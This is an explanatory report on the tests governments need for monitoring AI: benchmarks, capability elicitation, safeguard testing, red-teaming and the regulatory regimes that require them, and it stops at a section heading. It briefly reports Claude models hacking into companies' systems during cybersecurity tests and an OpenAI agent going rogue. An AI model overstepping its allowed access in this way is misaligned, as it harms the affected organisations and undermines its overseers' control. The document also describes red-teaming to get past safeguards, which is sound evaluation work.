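# Tests a government needs before it can monitor AI: standards for benchmarks, capability evaluation and red-teaming

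## What a government would monitor, and why the tests must come first

A monitoring regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a standing arrangement in which a government repeatedly measures AI systems so that it can act on the results. The government measures what the systems can do, how well developers' protections against misuse hold, and what happens to people once a system is in wide use. Since 2023 much of the effort has gone into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment, which a small number of companies build. Two government bodies test these models directly: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The European Union and several American states have placed legal duties on the developers.

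Governments already monitor prices, road traffic and infectious disease. A central bank can aim at an inflation target because statisticians first agreed which goods to price and how to weight them. Few measures of AI have that kind of agreement, and several governments have written requirements to test, or to report on testing, before anyone agreed how to test.

### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for a regime of this sort in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They objected that governments learned about AI mostly by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. The field was already producing usable data (test scores, papers, figures on computing power), but no government gathered it systematically.

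The proposal distinguishes measurement from monitoring. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, which even a rough measure can do. The first step is to decide what the government needs to know, and the second is to find out whether a tool for measuring it exists or has to be built. Monitoring is measurement that continues over time, so that officials can see change.

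AISI's work on hacking ability shows how repeated tests can track the pace of improvement, which a single score can't do. The institute estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can complete with a given reliability, often 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that faster trend.

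Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both AI systems already in use and new capabilities that had not yet reached the market. Governments would check systems in use for bias, unreliability in new settings and abilities that could be used for harm. The model for this was face recognition, where NIST had already compared more than a hundred products across demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing instead of occasional audits, because developers keep updating their products and earlier results may not apply to the new version. Governments could track new capabilities through published papers and test scores, and through research inputs such as data, money and computing power, which may give earlier warning than the scores. By comparing these measures across fields, a government could notice, for example, that AI for attacking computer systems was advancing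 faster than AI for defending them.

They thought the state should own the core of this work, setting the objectives and keeping the main datasets, while contractors supplied expertise. Otherwise, they feared, industry would control the standards and companies would evaluate their own systems. They thought their idea was most likely to fail if the measurement office produced numbers no policymaker needed, so they advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a decision that some department had to make.

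The paper forecasts what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy systems whose harms fell on other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond. The gap in knowledge between industry and government would widen until some deployment surprised policymakers and they passed hurried, ill-informed laws. Someone would eventually create measurement schemes, but most likely industry would fund them and they would serve its commercial interests.

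The forecast was never cleanly tested, because governments did act, though late and only in part. Britain founded its institute, AISI, in 2023, and it now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. There have still been surprises, which the public learned about from the AI companies themselves. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had gone rogue. Sandle reported for a news site that August that these disclosures had renewed the debate over British oversight.

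In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments analyse only commercially available systems, with no more access than an ordinary customer gets, but the institutes now test models before release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations by CAISI, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and noted that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The change makes sense because a customer's version may refuse to help with an attack that the underlying model could carry out, and a finding that arrives after release may be too late. But testing an unreleased model requires either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access, whereas anyone can test a product that is on sale.

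### Models, agents and the kinds of test

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text or some other output. An agent is a model plus software that lets it use tools such as a command line or a web browser, look at the results, and choose the next step, sometimes for hours. A model that is unimpressive in conversation can be very capable as an agent. A test result therefore applies to the whole system, including the tools and the amount of work the evaluator allowed, and a report that gives only the model's name is incomplete.

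An evaluation is any planned test of such a system. The main kinds are used to answer different questions, and the differences are easiest to see in a single example. Suppose a health ministry fears that criminals will use AI to break into hospital computers.

The ministry might start with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred hacking puzzles with one point for each solved. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, the ministry can compare a model's skill at such puzzles with that of rival models and track scores from year to year. A benchmark score alone does not show whether a real hospital is in danger.

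A government needs a capability evaluation to find out what an AI system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get the best out of it. The evaluator might build a replica of a hospital network, give the system proper tools and let it work for a long time. Benchmarks can be part of the evaluation, but the aim is to find the upper limit of the system's ability, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator stopped too soon.

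A safeguard test examines the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as training that makes the model refuse or a filter that reads the conversation and blocks it. The ministry would ask the public version of the model for help with the same attack, then see whether the safeguards block the request and how much effort it takes to get past them. AISI and CAISI have both done this kind of work. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked voluntarily with the two institutes to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards.

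In a red-team exercise, skilled people or other AI systems deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave, to learn how a determined opponent would do it and what the designers overlooked. Red-teaming is a method, so it overlaps with the other tests. Evaluators use it to attack safeguards and to trick an agent into leaking a password. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed exercise is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a better team or another week might have found a way in.

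Confusing these questions produces wrong answers. If the ministry ran its hacking puzzles on the public version and the model refused half of them, the score would depend on both the model's ability and how often it refused. A criminal who got around the refusals would then have a far more capable system than the score indicated. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore ask for versions without safeguards, and must then test the safeguards separately.

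### Who has to test

Six arrangements matter most at the end of 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that sets out one accepted way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers must meet those duties whether or not they sign the code. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing.

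California's SB 53 regulates more lightly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The law is narrower than SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors and tied penalties to the cost of computing power. SB 53 drops the audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

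New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the Californian pattern. The dates for all three state laws in the table come from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), and the date of the Illinois audits comes from "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

The US federal arrangement is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement. The White House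 finalised the resulting framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

| Regime | Who tests | Compulsory? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office can also run evaluations | The Code is optional; the AI Act's duties behind it are binding | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
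| California, SB 53 | The developer, by methods it chooses | Yes: publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Yes, for large developers: publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer; independent auditors check each year | Yes, for large developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
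| US voluntary framework | Federal agencies | No | Order of June 2026; framework final in August 2026 |
| UK voluntary testing | AISI | No | AISI founded November 2023 |

Under the three state laws, the developer does the testing. The US federal and UK governments do their own testing, but only on models that developers choose to share. Only the EU has both a public body that may evaluate a model itself and a legal power to demand access, and that power is just four months old.

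Britain's position is the most openly contested. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) rates AISI's record highly but points out that AISI cannot compel any company to share a model and relies on goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the same missing power among the gaps in British safeguards. The government has declined to fill this gap. In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

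### One model, two verdicts

Suppose Reynolds's critics won, and Parliament passed a law with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which further duties begin. The law requires extra safeguards before release for any model that can complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Two competent evaluators test the same model.

The first evaluator gives the model a plain command line and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. It measures a time horizon of about 40 minutes, a third of the threshold, and clears the model. The second evaluator supplies a fuller set of hacking tools and allows 50 million tokens. It measures a horizon of about four hours, twice the threshold, and does not clear the model.

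Although these evaluators are imaginary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports roughly the same two horizons for one recent frontier model when only the token budget was changed. For the most capable models, the same change moved the estimate from about two hours to about 14. Better tools could widen the gap further.

Neither evaluator has made an error or broken the law, which did not mention tools or budgets. A developer who dislikes the second result can commission the first, and a regulator would have no legal basis for objecting. If the main concern is a well-funded attacker, there is reason to prefer the larger budget, because AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound on what the model can do. The smaller budget could be defensible if the concern is casual misuse. Choosing a budget therefore means choosing which danger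 the law addresses, and this law leaves that choice to whoever runs the test.

Evaluators already use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. AISI and the security firm Irregular each measured how hacking success grows with effort, but AISI capped the number of tokens, while Irregular capped the number of turns. A turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. Both found that success increased with higher caps. But turns vary in length, so converting one cap into the other requires the full records of the runs.

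The token budget used in testing also affects the trends a government would monitor. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability measured by AISI is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An agency that raised its token budget between annual reports would report an acceleration caused partly by the larger budget.

Legislators can require a common test method without writing its numbers into the statute. They can lay down the duty and name a body to keep the method current, so that on any given day every evaluator works to the same tasks, tools, budget and pass mark. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves society exposed. That is a good reason to keep the numbers out of the statute, where a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens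 would already be out of date. The American order partly follows this approach by leaving the threshold to the NSA's director, but the benchmarking process is classified, so an evaluator outside government cannot repeat the measurement.

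## Choosing a benchmark and checking that it measures what is claimed

In the hacking example, both evaluators knew which tasks to set because the law named them. Usually an evaluator has to choose the tasks, and a larger token budget will not make up for a poor choice. An agency wants to measure a construct, meaning an ability or property such as skill at finding software flaws. Evaluators cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from scores on particular tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure, and external validity is the degree to which its results hold under real conditions of use.

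Evaluators often skip this reasoning. NIST acknowledges that many do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

### Three official guides

In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which software scores without a person judging each answer. The draft covers defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

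A second guide, *Best Practice*, addresses third-party evaluators, organisations that test models and are independent of the companies that made them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government institutes that includes AISI and CAISI, completed it in July 2026.

In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026). It presents a four-stage method an organisation can use to design its own assessment of an AI system. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation assembles "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks", and the blocks relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

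| Guide | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft; comments closed 31 March | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Other kinds of test; most of what concerns reliability |
| NAAIMES guide | Complete since July | Choosing and running automated tests that already exist | Building new tests, interpreting results, and tests of agents, safeguards or people working with AI |
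| TEVV-Athlon, NIST AI 200-2 | Draft; comments closed 6 October | Customised assessments of any kind of AI system | A common test, since each organisation builds its own |

NIST does not appear to have finalised either draft. This also affects the finished NAAIMES guide, which refers readers to AI 800-2 for much of the detail.

In all three, the purpose of the evaluation comes before the choice of test. This order guards against a familiar bureaucratic failure. A writer for Corporate Compliance Insights warns that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk, and reads TEVV-Athlon as an attempt to prevent this. But TEVV-Athlon's flexibility is a drawback for a monitoring regime, because if two agencies each design an assessment around their own objectives, nobody can compare their results.

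In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. They tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail on the same tasks, which its operator can plan around, or it may fail on different ones each time. An agency also has to know which use it is measuring for, because a criminal who can keep retrying needs only one success, while a hospital needs the system to work every time.

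### Working through the steps

Suppose a new model might help someone with no laboratory training do dangerous biological work, and an agency must decide whether the model needs extra safeguards before release. A contractor reports that the model scored 85% on a multiple-choice biology test with four options per question, and offers this as evidence that the model could give such help.

The agency should start from the decision the benchmark will inform. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle what that decision is, whom the work is for, and what results would change the next step. For example, the agency might plan to demand safeguards for any model that scores above 60%. If every recent model scores above 80%, the test cannot change the decision and there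 is little reason to run it.

Next the agency defines the construct. NAAIMES asks evaluators to fix a precise working definition in advance and to measure any component abilities separately. "Biological knowledge" is too loose, and a better definition would be the ability to guide an untrained person through a named, harmless procedure in an ordinary laboratory within two weeks. That takes factual knowledge as well as skill at diagnosing a failed experiment from a layman's description and noticing mistakes the user hasn't mentioned.

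Then the agency lists what the test leaves out. A written biology test, for example, omits manual skill, obtaining materials, and the days of back-and-forth a real project involves. The agency should publish this list with the score, since an official who sees only "85%" is likely to assume the test covered the omitted items.

The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks only at this point. Evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot includes many public ones. For each candidate, the evaluator writes down what it claims to measure, how well its construction supports that claim, and how it relates to the agency's objective. If no benchmark is suitable, the government can commission one. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, which should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)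 describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, now called CAISSI.

Someone with the right expertise should then read the test items. A working biologist would notice questions that have two defensible answers or that a guesser could answer by elimination. Wrong answer keys can distort more than accuracy scores. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that solved a misgraded task and was rightly confident looked overconfident because its answer was marked wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved.

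If a benchmark's questions are too easy or too hard, all the models get similar scores and the test cannot separate them. A score also needs baselines. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing earns 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 85% implies that k is 80%. Even that is an overestimate, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will guess better than chance. Human baselines are more informative. If beginners with a search engine also score 85%, the model's result is unremarkable. But a baseline from a dozen volunteers would be too unreliable to use, and NAAIMES calls for baselines that are themselves statistically robust.

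To check coverage, the evaluator compares the items with the full range of tasks the construct includes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from their questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Biology exams probably similarly favour facts that an examiner can mark quickly.

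The last check is for contamination, which means that a model has seen test questions or answers during training. A contaminated model may recall the answer without being able to solve the problem. Public questions spread across the web, and developers train on much of the web, so contamination can happen without cheating. Developers can also overfit without copying any questions, if they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular test. One way to detect the problem is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues note that scores fell significantly in the case of GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems. They also recommend that benchmark designers keep some items unpublished and include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people find copies of the test in training data.

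### From a biology score to a novice at the bench

Even if the contractor's test passes all these checks, the agency still has to accept four things to get from a score of 85% to the claim about a novice. These are that the score reflects knowledge of biology, that the model can apply that knowledge to practical problems, that it can explain the solution to a novice, and that the novice would have failed without the model's help. The test gives good evidence for the first and hardly any for the others.

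Much of the problem is the multiple-choice format. A typical item might ask which of four temperatures suits one step in copying DNA. A beginner whose experiment has produced nothing doesn't know which step went wrong and has no list of four possible causes to choose from. Bean and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests are easy to score but can be gamed and rarely reflect real use. Free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to mark.

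NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, has only a conceptual relation to it, or predicts the outcome of interest. The biology test has a conceptual relation at best, so the agency needs further evidence that its scores reflect the construct. For example, the agency could rank twenty models by their scores on the biology test, and again by their scores on a test in which they diagnose failed experiments in free text. Similar rankings would support the connection. But if the biology ranking matched the models' ranking on a law examination just as closely, the biology test would mostly be measuring general ability.

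An uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help, would give more direct evidence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft of guidance on these studies for comment on 24 November.

The multiple-choice test is still useful as a quick first screen. A model that scored 30%, barely above chance, would probably make a poor tutor, provided the evaluator had checked that it was not refusing to answer. If a model scores 85%, the screen cannot clear it, and the agency should commission a more realistic test. The agency should not announce that the model can help novices, because nobody has yet observed novices attempting the task with its help.

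### How often benchmarks fall short

The biology case is invented, but its faults are common. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these down with keyword searches and then a language model. From the remaining papers, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced benchmarks. The reviewers then answered a set of questions about each one.

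About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their items only from whatever dataset was readily available. About half of the papers (53%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what was claimed, and only 16% used error bars or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

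These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same papers reached only moderate agreement, about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review. Regulators encounter many of these tests, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better.

A review of this kind shows whether designers argued for their tests, but it can't show whether the tests work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias or refusal. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label and ranked the models on each benchmark. For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if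 the order is identical and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, tended to correlate about as strongly as those with the same label, which suggests that they may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, so a model that ranked well on one could rank badly on another.

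The researchers also checked individual benchmarks they suspected were mislabelled. They took a benchmark's average correlation with the tests in another group, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the rest of its own group. A positive result suggests that the benchmark belongs in the other group. BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a regulator who relies on it to assess bias may be looking at a measure of reasoning.

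Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. Two benchmarks may define bias differently, and each may measure its own version well. The study also left out multi-turn tests, which excludes most work on agents. Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests, and comparing benchmarks this way takes little work once the scores exist.

### What automatic scoring favours

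Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject. This lends weight to a general objection to automated testing, that evaluators who commit to automatic scoring will choose constructs a machine can mark and neglect the rest. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the one in the key. It is hard to use exact matching to score whether an explanation would make sense to a frightened patient or a confused beginner.

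NAAIMES accepts the objection but replies that automated tests are affordable at scale and apply the same standard to every model. Evaluators should treat the decision to automate as a separate step, ask whether it distorts what the test is meant to measure, and compare the automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also combine automated tests with periodic human review.

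The comparison with human judgements answers only part of the objection. It will show if an automated grader marks good answers wrong, but not if the test contains the wrong questions, because the human markers will be reading answers to those same questions. The reply therefore depends mostly on the advice to keep some human review as well, which is also the expensive part. In the biology case, it would mean paying specialists to read long conversations between the model and real beginners and identify what the multiple-choice items had missed.

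### Saturation and long series

A valid benchmark can still become saturated, which means that strong models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many disciplines, was supposed to last. Phan and colleagues reported in "Humanity's Last Exam" (January 2025) that the best model scored 8%. Less than two years later, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model had tools, which may account for some of the rise.

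The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It left little room for higher scores from the start, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5" (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. As an indication of how benchmarks turn over, the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in its current index and 14 "legacy" ones, including the original Humanity's Last Exam.

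A company comparing this month's models can switch to a harder test, but a government measuring how fast an ability grows over five years cannot directly compare 74% on the old test with 68% on the new one, because the scores are on different scales.

Educational testers handle this with item response theory, which Desai and colleagues also used. In its simplest form, each model has an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. For a model three units above the difficulty, the probability is already 95%, and one more unit raises it only to 98%. The same improvement in ability therefore barely changes the score on a saturated test.

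To link an old test with a new one, the agency runs both on the same models while the old test can still tell models apart. Suppose a model scores 95% on the old questions and 27% on the new. By the formula, its ability is three units above the difficulty of the old questions and one unit below that of the new, so the new questions are four units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test is therefore four units above the old questions, and the agency can plot both models on one scale. In practice it would use many models and estimate the difficulty of each question separately.

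The agency can also refresh a test gradually. If it replaces a third of the items each year, the remaining two-thirds link one year's scale to the next. If it instead replaced the whole test every three years, it would have separate three-year series of scores that it couldn't compare with each other, unless it had run the old and new tests side by side.

Linking fails if models have memorised the old questions but not the new ones. Their inflated old scores make the new questions look harder than they are, so every later model seems more capable than it is. Linking also fails if the two tests measure different things, since the formula assumes a single underlying ability. Desai and colleagues caution that this assumption probably doesn't hold for every benchmark they examined. The agency must also be able to rerun last year's models, so it needs an agreement with developers before those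 models are withdrawn.

### Public and secret items

The main argument for keeping test items secret is that items used for several years have to stay out of training data. The other is that a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material. That material includes datasets on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, as well as techniques for getting round safeguards.

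Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Because the Princeton group could examine the tasks in τ-bench, it could show that grading errors had distorted the results. Desai and colleagues compared only benchmarks with public data, so they would have left out a secret government test. When the questions are hidden, a developer whose model does badly cannot show that they were flawed, and the public cannot check a good result.

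In July 2026, NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to try one way of testing models on hidden data. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers supply an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data in a closed environment. Both learn how the models performed, but the model providers never receive the questions.

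The programme opened with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on tuning quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that confine single electrons), 10,000 on judging variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in images. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

NIST keeps the answers to AITE's tests hidden, but it will publish the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for every eligible model by name, and it posts a test plan for each task. Outsiders can therefore criticise a test's design, though not its individual items. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive but unclassified material. It also warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because AITE has so few datasets and tasks.

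AITE is a promising template for monitoring, but it is small. It started with results from a single model. Participation is voluntary, and none of the first three tests concerns a dangerous ability. It also depends on developers handing over their models, which companies may resist if their models are valuable. CAISI is looking for ways around this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under an agreement that NIST announced in March 2026, they will use OpenMined's software for evaluations that meet the security needs of both the model's developer and the data's owner.

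An agency can publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. For example, it can write 600 items, divide them at random, and publish half. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally hard, so a model that scores 80% on the public half and 60% on the secret half has very probably seen the public questions or been tuned to them. The public half lets anyone judge the style and quality of the test. Independent specialists can inspect the secret half under a confidentiality agreement, and the agency can publish harmless items when it retires them, so that critics can eventually check the old scores.

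## Finding out the most a model can do

Even a well-chosen benchmark gives falsely reassuring scores if the evaluator sets the test up badly. Suppose the health ministry tests an agent on its replica hospital network, but the command line it gives the agent cuts off long outputs. The agent never sees the line containing a password and scores zero, as would an agent with no hacking ability. Serious test programmes have problems of this kind too. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review by AISI staff of 6,390 transcripts from their own tests. The transcripts, which are full records of what an agent read, wrote and did, showed refusals and faults in the use of tools.

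Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and computing budget so that a test shows what a model can do. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training. Many people who could not afford that much extra training could still write a better prompt or add a tool. An evaluator who skips this work may therefore be testing a much weaker system than a criminal would build from the same model.

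### Best or typical performance

A government worried about misuse should want to know a model's best performance, since attackers will use whatever set-up works. A hospital deciding whether a model may summarise patients' notes needs to know the typical performance of the version it would buy, with the prompts its staff would write. Elicitation still matters there, because a confusing test prompt would understate how well the model works on the ward, and an expert's prompt might overstate it.

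An agency comparing models should always score the answers in the same way, but NAAIMES's July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A prompt that works well for one model but poorly for another reveals little about what the second could do. To keep the comparison fair, the agency can give each model the same amount of tuning effort.

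The best a model can do also depends on who is using it. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that sign it to match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk and the way customers are expected to use the model. Companies must also give their evaluators "adequate" computing budgets and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

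The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers had disclosed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their elicitation methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though some of them may have used such methods without reporting it.

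### From the first prompt to the final score

The evaluator should divide the test items before trying anything. NAAIMES recommends three sets with no items in common. An exploratory set of two to five items is for experimenting by hand. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, is for choosing between prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set. The evaluator doesn't look at this set until tuning is over, and uses it only for the reported result. If the ministry had 100 hacking tasks, it might put 4 in the exploratory set, 72 in the tuning set and 24 in the evaluation set.

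The guide describes these percentages as a rule of thumb. The absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more, so an evaluator with 10,000 items wouldn't need to use 7,000 of them for tuning. The ministry, by contrast, has too few tasks, and each of its 24 final tasks is worth more than four percentage points. If a test consists of one long exercise, it can't be split, so the evaluator has to tune on a different exercise.

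For the exploratory tasks, the ministry's evaluator reads every transcript to look for misunderstood instructions and broken tools, and checks that early results roughly match the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean the company hosting the model is running a degraded version, such as one compressed to save money.

Tuning then covers these settings:

1. Prompts. The evaluator rewords ambiguous instructions and tries asking the model to break the task into parts.
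2. Tools. A hacking agent needs at least a command line, and may need software that manages its notes or lets several copies of the model criticise each other's work.
3. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally helps and costs more, but the benefit varies by subject.
4. Number of attempts. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds measures something different from the average success rate.
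5. Computing budget, usually a cap on tokens per attempt.
6. Safeguards. The evaluator records whether they were on or off and why, along with any methods it used to get round them.

The evaluator logs every change, including the ones it abandons. The ministry's log might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Run | Change | Reason | Solved, of 72 tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: plain prompt, command line, 2.5 million tokens | Starting point | 18 |
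| 2 | Version without refusal training | Model refused 11 tasks | 25 |
| 3 | Tool that shows long outputs in full | Agent missed passwords | 33 |
| 4 | Prompt asks for a written plan (dropped) | Agent repeated failed attacks | 31 |
| 5 | Higher reasoning effort, without the plan | Agent overlooked simple routes | 38 |
| 6 | 50 million tokens | Many attempts hit the cap | 47 |

The final set-up solves 65% of the tuning tasks and 14 of the 24 unseen tasks, or 58%. The ministry should report the 58%. An outsider can use the log to judge whether the evaluator made a serious effort and to see how many set-ups the evaluator tried. That number matters because trying many set-ups and keeping the best inflates the score.

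Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt. The measured scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 63%, or 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, even though that prompt is no better than the others. If the law required extra safeguards at 60%, there would be an 88% chance that at least one prompt reached the threshold by luck.

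In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because the errors are not independent. The model gets some easy items right whatever the prompt. But the evaluator can't know how much smaller without testing the winning prompt on new items, where its expected score falls back to 50%. NAAIMES calls failing to keep these items separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

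The inflation would give a cautious regulator a very uneven margin of safety, because its size depends on how many prompts are tried. A model tested with 20 prompts would look more dangerous than an equally able model tested with two, and a developer could lower its model's score by trying fewer prompts.

### What larger budgets revealed

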